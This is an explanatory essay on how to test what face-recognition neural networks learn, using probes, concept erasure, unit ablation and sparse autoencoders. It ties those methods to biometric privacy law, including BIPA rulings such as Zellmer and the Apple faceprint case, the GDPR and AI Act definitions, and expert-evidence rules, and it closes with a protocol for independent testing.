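For faces, one could toss a coin for each person and give all of that person's photographs the same label, heads or tails. Suppose two probes get these results on new photographs of people they were trained on:

| Probe | Broad or narrow nose | Heads or tails | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
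| Small | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it can predict labels assigned by coin toss almost as well as it predicts noses. The small probe therefore provides better evidence that the activations contain information about noses.

A probe can memorise labels especially easily in a face-recognition network, because training gives photographs of the same person similar internal representations. Even if each person's label was assigned by coin toss, the probe only has to identify the person and repeat the label. This doesn't work for people who weren't in the probe's training data, so its accuracy on coin-toss labels should fall to about 50% when it is tested on them.

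Testing on new people still leaves other explanations open. Diniz and Schwartz found that probes could already decode many attributes from early layers, which can contain more than 800,000 values. They considered whether any set of early-layer values that large would be enough to predict simple attributes. Running the same probes on a network with random weights would help check this.

A probe for one property may also be detecting another. Suppose, as an invented example, that annotators call 40% of men and 10% of women big-nosed. In a test with equal numbers of big-nosed and other faces, drawn from a population that is half male, 80% of the big-nosed people and 40% of the rest would be men. A probe that labeled every man big-nosed and every woman not would be right 70% of the time without any information about noses. An accuracy like the 72.6% in Diniz and Schwartz's results is therefore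 hard to interpret without separate tests for men and women.

### Erasing a property

A probe that actually reads the width of the nose doesn't show that the network uses it. The next layer may cancel it out, as in the example where subtracting one unit from the other removed the eye distance. Diniz and Schwartz nevertheless concluded from their results that hats and eyeglasses are relevant for recognition, and Dhar and colleagues ranked the importance of attributes by how well the activations expressed them. These conclusions may be right, since people often wear the same accessories, but confirming them requires a test that changes the activations.

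One such test, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed for language models and called amnesic probing, removes the property and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Methods for removing a property from activations are known as concept erasure. The simplest takes the weights of a linear probe, scales them to a vector *w* of length 1, and removes the part of the activations that lies in that direction:

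$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of the same man are (2, 2, 1) with a beard and (−2, 2, 1) without one, and a probe detects the beard from the first number. The embeddings' cosine similarity is 1/9, or about 0.11. Setting the first number to 0 turns both embeddings into (0, 2, 1) and raises their similarity to 1. Setting the third number to 0 instead only lowers the similarity from 0.11 to 0, so the large effect is specific to the beard direction. The system was using the beard to compare the photographs, which made it harder to recognize them as the same man.

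The effect of erasing a property depends on where the researcher erases it. Erasing it in an early layer may leave the output unchanged, because the later layers may not use the erased direction. The final embeddings are compared directly by cosine similarity, which uses every number in them. A property that a linear probe can read from embeddings of equal length will therefore usually affect similarity, though the effect may be tiny.

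*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that privacy researchers have used to remove attributes such as sex or age from face embeddings while preserving identity. If these methods work as intended, face recognition doesn't need those attributes, though the original network may still use them. A test of whether it does should measure both how much the similarity scores change when an attribute is removed and how many decisions change.

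Erasure has two main weaknesses. After the researcher removes one direction, another probe may still detect the property elsewhere in the activations. Removing a direction can also remove other information, so erasing "big nose" might erase part of the difference between men and women. Careful researchers therefore check that new probes fail after the erasure, and compare its effect with the effect of erasing other directions along which the activations vary about as much.

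### Switching units off

Researchers can set selected units to zero instead of erasing a direction. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* with VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to recognise faces. They used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to find units whose responses differed between people. Some of these units responded strongly to a single celebrity, others to several.

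The team then switched off units and measured how well they could still tell the celebrities apart using each layer's activations. For comparison, they also switched off randomly chosen units.

| Units switched off | Effect on telling people apart |
|---|---|
| All single-person units | Similar to switching off a random 10% of all units |
| All several-person units | Performance comparable to the intact network |
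| Both groups | Similar to switching off a random 30% of all units |
| A random 70% to 90% of all units | The network could no longer distinguish the people |

Either group could largely make up for the loss of the other, so switching off one at a time has the same drawback as hiding only the eyes or only the mouth.

The results are only limited evidence that these units are especially important. If the two groups together made up 30% of all units, switching them off would do no more damage than switching off random units. A fair comparison would switch off the same number of random units in each layer. Wang and colleagues also seem to have measured performance with a separate classifier trained on the activations, as in their other tests. If so, they measured what could still be decoded after the units were switched off, not how the network's own answers changed.

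A further problem for the dispute between Hashmi and Turk is that a unit that responds to one celebrity could be responding to her nose, her complexion or a pattern nobody has named. Wang and colleagues reported that the activation maps of these units matched the eyes, nose and mouth, but such maps show only where on the face a unit responds, not which property it responds to. Testing the role of nose shape would require finding units whose activity varies with nose shape across many people, switching them off, and checking whether the network's scores stop responding to altered noses.

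### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units are often difficult to interpret because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts an embedding *x* into a much longer list *a*, in which nearly all numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list:

$$a = \max(0,\ W_1x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2a + b_2$$

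Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to *x*, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of the numbers in *a* at zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one property, such as baldness. No one specifies these properties in advance.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to face recognition since at least 2024, when *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* appeared. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues published a software library for the method in *FaceMINT* (2025), and Todorov and colleagues then automated the search for what the autoencoders' features mean. They trained autoencoders on about 17 million embeddings from each of four recognition networks. Each autoencoder turned the 512 numbers of an embedding into 8,192 features, of which about 32 were active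 for a typical face.

To find a feature for "bald", the team had an image-and-text model select the 1,024 photographs that best matched the description and the 1,024 that matched it least. They scored each feature by subtracting the fraction of the second group in which it was active from the fraction of the first. A feature active in 900 of the bald photographs and 50 of the others would score 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. They call this a selectivity score, but it is unrelated to the selectivity measured with control tasks. They kept a feature only if at least 80% of the photographs that activated it most also fitted the description.

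Todorov and colleagues also added some of the baldness direction to embeddings, used a separate network to turn the results back into pictures, and measured whether the people looked balder. The baldness score rose for all four recognition networks, by between 0.28 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the direction contains information about baldness that the picture-generating network can use, but not that baldness affects whether the recognition network matches two faces.

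In another, more relevant experiment, they pushed one embedding of each LFW pair strongly along each feature direction in turn and counted how many genuine pairs the system then rejected. The four networks rejected 0.20% to 0.33% of genuine pairs before the change and 0.63% to 0.73% after a push in the most harmful direction, an increase of at most 0.50 percentage points.

The test isn't sensitive enough to show that the features hardly matter for recognition. The threshold was lenient, since it accepted one impostor pair in 100. If the direction is at right angles to the embedding, a push of this strength turns the embedding by 45 degrees. The similarity of a genuine pair might fall from 0.60 to 0.60/√2, or about 0.42, and the system could still accept it. The experiment shows that no single feature direction can easily prevent a match at that threshold. To measure how much recognition relies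 on the features, the team would have had to report the changes in similarity or set a stricter threshold.

The reconstructions also leave out a good deal. Their average cosine similarity with the original embeddings was between 0.77 and 0.83, an angle of 34 to 40 degrees. Todorov and colleagues report that the autoencoders in *FaceMINT* reached a similarity of almost 1.00 but used up to 65,536 features, with 200 to 400 active at once. An expert may therefore have to choose between a short description that omits part of the embedding and a nearly complete one that is much harder to read.

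### Features without names

Read charitably, Turk claims that the network uses patterns that no person would name. Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding such patterns because they don't start from a list of facial features. But the search in *SCOUT* starts from typed descriptions, so it finds only features that people can describe. The features it finds for baldness and smiling show that an embedding contains some things people notice, but they don't show whether it also contains features that match no description.

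Some researchers argue that unnamed features are to be expected. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, so the set of faces that activate a feature is a concept whether or not a language has a word for it. The paper cites earlier work arguing that units which seem to respond to unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern. A feature may look incoherent to an expert only because the expert has no word for the pattern.

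People can also make the opposite mistake, since they readily see meaning where there is none. Diniz and Schwartz mention earlier research in which people found interpretable patterns in random combinations of a network's units. An expert who decides that sixteen faces that activate a feature all have "strong jaws" may be making the same mistake. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore requires explanations to be testable in controlled experiments. Researchers could test the jaw explanation by altering the jaw's shape in new photographs and checking whether the feature responds.

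People may also notice a feature they have no name for. To test this, researchers could show volunteers faces that strongly activate an unnamed feature and faces that don't, then ask them to sort new faces into the two groups. If the volunteers succeed, the feature is human-notable in a reasonable sense, even if nobody can say what it is. If they fail after plenty of practice, the feature is a good candidate for the kind of pattern Turk described.

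An expert would still need to show how much such features contribute to recognition. They could rebuild each embedding twice, once from the features that people can recognise and once from all the others, and measure how well each version matches genuine pairs and rejects impostor pairs. Todorov and colleagues did not report such a comparison. It would also be inconclusive with their autoencoders, because both versions would omit any information that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

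## What courts and regulators need to know

The facts a judge needs about a face-recognition network depend on the law, so they differ between Illinois and the European Union, and between a privacy lawsuit and a criminal trial. A judge seldom needs a complete account of what the network has learned.

### "Scan of face geometry"

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on such an identifier and used to identify a person. A company that collects either without written notice and consent owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once from the same company for the same biometrics, according to Squire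 Patton Boggs' *2025 Year-In-Review*.

The Act doesn't define "scan" or "geometry". Facebook argued that a scan requires an express measurement, such as the distance between someone's eyes, nose and ears. Donato rejected this in his 2018 order, relying on dictionary definitions. To scan something can mean to examine it systematically to obtain data, and "geometry" in everyday use can mean a configuration, or "relative arrangement of parts or elements". Neither definition requires measuring distances, depths or angles. Donato added that the legislature clearly intended to regulate new biometric technology whatever form it took.

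Under his reading, the users' lawyers didn't have to find a variable for eye distance in the code, or a unit in the network that measures it. They didn't have to prove that the network relies mainly on geometry or would fail without it. Turk's statement that the software doesn't "explicitly detect" facial features was not a defence by itself.

It still matters whether the software examines how the parts of a face are arranged. The alignment step does, since it locates the eyes, nose and mouth, but a jury could decide that coordinates used only to position a crop are not an identifier that Facebook collected. For the face signature, the most relevant evidence is an experiment like that of Strehle and colleagues, who moved the eyes and mouth and found that two other networks' embeddings changed more than the pixels did. A network that told people apart only by skin texture would be a harder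 case, because its embeddings would identify people without describing any arrangement of parts. Turk's claim, read in its strongest form, would therefore have been a real defence for the recognition step if the jury had believed it.

### Whether a face signature can identify anyone

Six years later, a federal appeals court decided a similar case, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, on a different question. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Donato had ruled against him because Facebook could hardly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. Judge Ryan Nelson (2024), writing for a three-judge panel, rejected that reason because BIPA protects any "person", not only customers. Zellmer still lost because the panel held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone and that Facebook's signatures of non-users could not.

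Zellmer argued that everything on the Act's list counts as a biometric identifier, whether or not it can identify anyone. The phrase "used to identify an individual" appears only in the definition of biometric information, not in the definition of biometric identifiers. Nelson replied that in ordinary English an identifier is something that identifies, and that every item on the list can identify a person in the right circumstances. A scan of face geometry that can't identify anyone is therefore outside the Act. This condition is in addition to the one in the 2018 order, so a company that wins on identification no longer has to argue about geometry.

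The panel's account of the technology came largely from Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager. In a sworn declaration, he stated that the numbers in a signature reveal no geometric information, do not correspond to features like the eyes or nose, and cannot be reverse-engineered. Nelson repeated these statements when describing the software and mentioned no experiment supporting them. McCoy could not have established these claims from the software's design, but a probe could have tested them.

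Some evidence in the case went against the panel's statement that nobody could derive information about a person from a signature. Zellmer showed that a signature could be used to predict a person's age and gender. Nelson answered that gender only halves the number of possible people. That is a good answer on identification, but someone who can predict gender from a signature has still learned something about the person. Todorov and colleagues also turned embeddings back into pictures of faces, so a court shouldn't assume that embeddings are irreversible.

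The better support for the panel's conclusion is that Facebook had no stored template for Zellmer and deleted each signature immediately after comparing it with the templates of certain users. This reason does not depend on what the numbers in a signature contain. The same network's signature of one of those users could identify that user, because Facebook had a named template to compare it with.

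Whether an embedding can identify someone depends on the collection that the software searches. Suppose a network accepts one impostor comparison in 10,000, as in the ArcFace result on IJB-C. If it compares a new face with the templates of 300 friends, we should expect 0.03 false matches. If it uses the same embedding to search 10 million strangers, we should expect about 1,000. An expert who testifies that a signature "can identify" people should state the size of the collection, whether it contains names, and how often the search gives a wrong answer. Facebook's software made at least one such error when it matched Zellmer to a woman.

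Nelson limited his conclusion to "the record before us", so another plaintiff with better evidence could get a different result. The unresolved issue is the question in Ferrero's (2025) title, *Identifiable to Whom?* Technology & Marketing Law Blog pointed out that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California but not Illinois, is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and other courts might not follow it.

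### Photo hashes and virtual make-up

*Martell v. X Corp.*, decided in the Northern District of Illinois four days before *Zellmer*, concerned software that probably does operate on pixels without recognising faces. Mark Martell had uploaded a photograph of himself to X, which checked it with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft product that computes a hash of an image to find copies of it. He argued that a hash of any picture with a face in it must include a scan of the face.

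Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed the suit. He reasoned that the hash might represent the photograph as a whole, and that checking whether two images are the same doesn't imply using facial geometry. The hash could be a biometric identifier if the software located the faces and saved their geometry, but Martell had alleged no facts to show this. Harjani also required that the identifier be usable to identify a person, and asked how a business could otherwise notify that person and get consent.

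His reasoning about hashes is technically sound. An average hash also uses every pixel, so the phrase "analyses all the pixels" doesn't distinguish it from Facebook's network. They differ in their outputs, because two separate photographs of one person will usually have quite different hashes but similar face signatures. An expert could check this in an afternoon.

Harjani contrasted Martell's complaint with earlier ones that courts had declined to dismiss. The plaintiff in a case against Google alleged that software recorded her distinct facial measurements. Plaintiffs suing Clearview AI, which sells face searches, alleged that it recorded the shape of people's cheekbones and the distances between eyes, nose and ears. Judges must accept factual allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so these rulings aren't findings about how the software worked or evidence that modern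 networks store distances between facial features.

Lawsuits over virtual try-on tools show even more clearly that the legal question is now whether a company can identify people. Software that puts lipstick on a customer's picture has to find the lips, so proving that it locates facial features doesn't require examining its neural network. Yet a suit against Estée Lauder failed in January 2024 because the customers hadn't shown that the company could identify them (Brown, *Estee Lauder Beats Lawsuit Over Website Virtual Try-On Feature*). In June 2026, a judge allowed a similar suit against MAC Cosmetics to continue because the customer had plausibly alleged that the scans could identify people (Wood, 2026, *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit*).

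How such software works may still decide a case for a very large group. In *Svoboda v. Amazon* (December 2025), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, let hundreds of thousands of people sue together over a try-on tool. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* explains that the court treated how the software works as a question common to all of them. One well-designed experiment could therefore provide evidence that applies to every member of such a class.

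### The Apple trial and other recent cases

A jury may soon consider both parts of the legal test in *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a case that began in 2020 and concerns the iPhone's Photos app, which groups pictures of the same person. The app computes "faceprints" of 128 numbers, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). Apple argued that the feature doesn't involve biometrics or determine anyone's actual identity (MLex, *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature*, 2025).

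On 30 September 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel denied most of both sides' requests for a ruling without trial (Provance and Parrish, *5 BIPA Lessons For Businesses From Apple Faceprint Ruling*, 2026). She left it to a jury to decide whether faceprints are a scan of face geometry and whether they can identify an individual, and set the trial for April 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Albanian outlet 24-ore (*Padia për "gjurmët e fytyrës"*, 2026).

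The facts about identification favour Apple less than they favoured Facebook in *Zellmer*. When Rosenstengel allowed the users to sue as a class in June, she noted that Apple knows the names and email addresses of its device users. She framed the issue as whether Apple can identify them from their faceprints "alone or in combination with users' personal information", according to Legal Newsline's *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). An expert in that case would have to test the faceprints both on their own and together with Apple's other data.

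Courts also ask who controls the data. In August 2026, in *G.T. v. Samsung*, the Seventh Circuit held that BIPA covers a company only if it controls the biometric data. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA does not reach biometric data* (2026) explains that supplying phones and software that create face templates was not enough. The court assumed without deciding that the templates were biometric identifiers or information (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Apple raised a similar defence, but some of its users' data is on its iCloud servers. Rosenstengel rejected the argument that encryption put this data beyond Apple's control, because a company that runs the software and the servers could remove the encryption or delete the data. Evidence about who holds the encryption keys can settle such a dispute, regardless of whether the network relies on facial features.

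In a newer suit, the plaintiff tries to prove that a chatbot scans faces by citing what it writes about them. Scott Wilson sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok on 12 October 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Not Just A Selfie* (2026). When users upload a selfie and ask for a rating, Grok comments on features such as the angle of the jaw. Wilson argues in the complaint that Grok can't report this angle without locating and measuring the jaw.

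A reported jaw angle doesn't show that the model scanned the face, because a language model can write a plausible number without measuring anything. An expert could easily test this by altering one photograph so that the jaw angle is 115, 120, 125 and 130 degrees, and asking the model for the angle each time. If the answers rise with the true values, the model obtains information about the jaw from the picture. If it answers 120 every time, the reports are no evidence of a scan. The complaint also relies on edits that change someone's expression but keep the person recognisable. The software might partly be copying pixels from the upload in those edits, so a picture of the same person from a new angle would be better evidence.

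### European definitions

Article 4(14) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The definition doesn't mention geometry, so an embedding that works only through unnamed patterns in the skin would meet it as easily as one based on the distance between the eyes. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Turk's account of Facebook's software would therefore not be a defence under the GDPR, even if it were entirely correct.

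The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines biometric data in Article 3(34) almost as the GDPR does, but omits the requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Read literally, the definition could cover the lip positions that a virtual try-on tool computes, even if nobody can be identified from them. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, calls for interpreting the term in light of the GDPR, so lawyers can disagree about how much the omission changes.

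| Law | What the data must be | Must it be able to identify someone? | Do the features used matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA, 2018 order | A scan of an arrangement of facial parts | The order didn't turn on this | Yes, since skin texture alone may not be enough |
| BIPA after *Zellmer* | The same | Yes | Yes, but only if the data can identify someone |
| GDPR | The result of technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics | Yes | No |
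| AI Act | The same | Not according to the definition's wording | No |

The AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to uses it classifies as high-risk. For biometrics, these are remote identification, sorting people by sensitive attributes, and recognising emotions. They don't include verification that only confirms people are who they claim to be. The classification depends on a system's purpose, and only indirectly on the information in its embeddings. Researchers can decode sex and age from many embeddings, but this doesn't turn every face-recognition system into one that sorts people by sex. An operator who added a probe for a sensitive attribute and used its output might well create a system that sorts people by that attribute.

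The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety rules.

Regulators will sometimes need more than source code to check compliance. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows a notified body (an organisation that certifies systems before they go on the market) to demand access to the trained model and its parameters if other means prove insufficient. This is the right kind of access for investigating what a network has learned.

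### When a US court will hear an expert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions in US federal courts. Under its current wording, in force since December 2023, the side offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
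4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said judges may consider factors such as whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and how often it is wrong. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge need not accept an opinion whose only connection to the data is the expert's word.

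A judge can apply these standards separately to each part of an expert's opinion. In the Facebook case, a judge could have admitted what the two experts said about the code and excluded their conclusions about what the trained network had learned.

Heat maps are open to challenge because their error rate is unknown. Researchers grade them by deletion and insertion scores, but nobody has established how often it is wrong to conclude that the network used the eyes when a map is red over them. Probes have error rates, but these measure how accurately a property can be decoded, not whether the network uses it. An experiment that compares a geometric change with a control fits the rule better, because another expert can repeat it and calculate the uncertainty of the result.

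A proposed Rule 707 would apply the first requirement and the last three to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, such as a printed match score or a chatbot's written comparison of two faces. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. The rule still needs Supreme Court approval and a review period in Congress, among other steps, so it can't take effect before December 2027. It would have made little difference to the dispute between Hashmi and Turk, because Rule 702 already covers human experts.

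### Access to the system

An expert can't test software that its owner keeps secret. In a civil case, the parties can usually demand relevant evidence from each other, and a judge can order the experts to keep trade secrets confidential. Criminal defendants often face a further obstacle, because the police may have used a private company's software or asked another agency to run the search.

*State v. Arteaga* (2023), from a New Jersey appeals court, is the leading decision in favour of giving defendants access to information about face-recognition searches. Police investigating a robbery sent an image from surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, whose face-recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses later picked out his photograph. The trial judge refused his lawyers' request for details of the search, but the appeals court reversed. It held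 that the software's design, operation and error rates were relevant to whether the search was reliable. It also reasoned that the technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga before seeing it.

Willie Lynch wanted the other photographs that a face-recognition search had returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled against him because he couldn't show that the people in those photographs resembled him. That is difficult to show without seeing the photographs.

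The risk of a false match depends more directly on the quality of the image, the number of people in the database and the match threshold than on whether the network uses noses, so these are usually more useful for a defendant like Arteaga to know. Lawyers should therefore ask for the original and any edited images, the full list of candidates with their scores, and error rates for pictures of similar quality. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted supervised access to the code of a DNA program, but a similar order for a face network would also have to cover the weights.

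### A protocol for an independent expert

An independent expert could test the claims in the Facebook case, or in a future one, without settling every question about the network. The company would have to supply the weights, the detection and alignment software, and the threshold, in the versions used on the relevant dates. The expert could check the copy by running a few photographs through it and comparing the embeddings with those from the company's system.

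#### Predictions before results

Before testing, both sides should write down whether they expect the similarity score to fall more when a facial feature is moved than when an equally large pixel change is made elsewhere. They should also agree on one main test and on the smallest difference that would matter. Otherwise an expert could run twenty tests and report only the best result. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one of the twenty would seem to show that the network uses facial geometry even if it didn't.

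The expert should then try the whole procedure on systems with known answers. A program like Kanade's, which measures proportions, should pass the test for geometry, and an average hash should fail it. If the test doesn't distinguish them, the expert can't draw a conclusion from its result for a neural network.

#### Moving features

The main test needs photographs of perhaps 200 volunteers, two of each person. In one photograph, the expert moves the mouth or the eyes by a fixed amount. In a control version, the expert changes an area of cheek until the total pixel difference is the same. Both versions go through the system with the untouched second photograph, and the result for person *i* is

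$$D_i = s_i^{\text{control}} - s_i^{\text{moved}}$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.66 with the altered cheek and 0.58 with the moved mouth, *D* is 0.08. The average of all *n* people's results has an approximate 95% error range of

$$\bar{D} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the results. With 200 people, an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the range is 0.046 to 0.074. The expert should repeat the test with different lighting, and with paler and darker lips and eyes, to separate spacing from contrast.

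Alignment can spoil this test. Suppose the software scales every face so that the eyes are 40 pixels apart, and the expert has moved them to 44. The software will shrink the whole face to 40/44, or 91%, of its size. The eyes are then 40 pixels apart again, but a distance of 20 pixels from nose to mouth has become 18.2, so the network receives a face with the original eye distance and a shorter middle. The expert should run each picture twice, once through the normal system to show how the product behaves, and once with the alignment calculated from the unaltered photograph to show how the network responds to the intended change.

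A change in similarity doesn't always change the decision, so the expert should also count how many pairs of photos of the same person fall below the operating threshold. If 9 of 200 pairs do after the mouth moves, the observed rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 8.3%. Even if none do, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

#### Masking and erasure

To find out which areas matter, the expert replaces the eyes, nose and mouth, individually and in pairs, with realistic but uninformative substitutes. The expert uses equal areas of cheek and forehead as controls.

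For the erasure test, the expert trains a probe on a separate group of people to predict how far each person's eye spacing deviates from the average. The expert then removes from the embeddings the direction that the probe uses and measures how similarity and decisions change. As the usual controls, the expert checks that a new probe can't predict the deviation from the edited embeddings, and that removing other directions with equal variation has less effect.

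| Result | What it would establish | What it would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Moving features matters more than the controls, in every lighting and contrast condition | The network's output depends on the arrangement of features people can name | That it relies mainly on this arrangement, or uses no unnamed patterns |
| The effect depends entirely on the contrast of the moved feature | The output depends on the pixels around that feature | That the network responds to spacing as such |
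| Moving features matters no more than the controls, with a narrow error range | Any extra effect of these movements is too small to matter by the agreed standard | That the network uses no human-notable feature |
| Replacing the eyes matters more than replacing cheek | The output depends on the eye area | Whether shape, colour or skin texture is responsible |
| Erasing eye spacing matters more than erasing other directions | The comparison uses information that goes with eye spacing | That spacing itself, and not a correlated property, is responsible |

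The first result would support a finding of face geometry on Donato's reading of BIPA, but it would not satisfy *Zellmer*, which requires a separate test of identification. In that test, the expert would search for the volunteers in a collection like the company's and report how often the software finds the right person, the wrong person, or nobody.

#### Query access alone

Sometimes an expert can only submit photographs and read the system's output. If that output includes similarity scores, the expert can still run the tests that move or replace facial features, and can make heat maps by hiding parts of the picture. Probes and erasure require the embeddings or activations, so the expert can't use them. The expert also can't hold the alignment fixed, so the results describe the whole product rather than the recognition network alone.

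A system that returns only "match" or "no match" gives less information per query, but the expert can search for where the result changes. Suppose the system still returns a match when the expert moves the mouth by 1 pixel, but not by 9. Testing 5 pixels and then halving the remaining range each time narrows the range containing the change to a quarter of a pixel after five queries. This assumes that larger movements never restore the match, which the expert should check at a few other distances. Repeating the search with changes to the cheek shows whether the system tolerates a larger pixel change there.

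The owner may update an online system without notice, so the expert should resubmit the first photographs at the end of testing. If the answers differ, the system has changed or behaves inconsistently, and the earlier results can't safely be combined with the later ones. Even if the answers match, the results describe only the software on the day of the test, not an earlier version.
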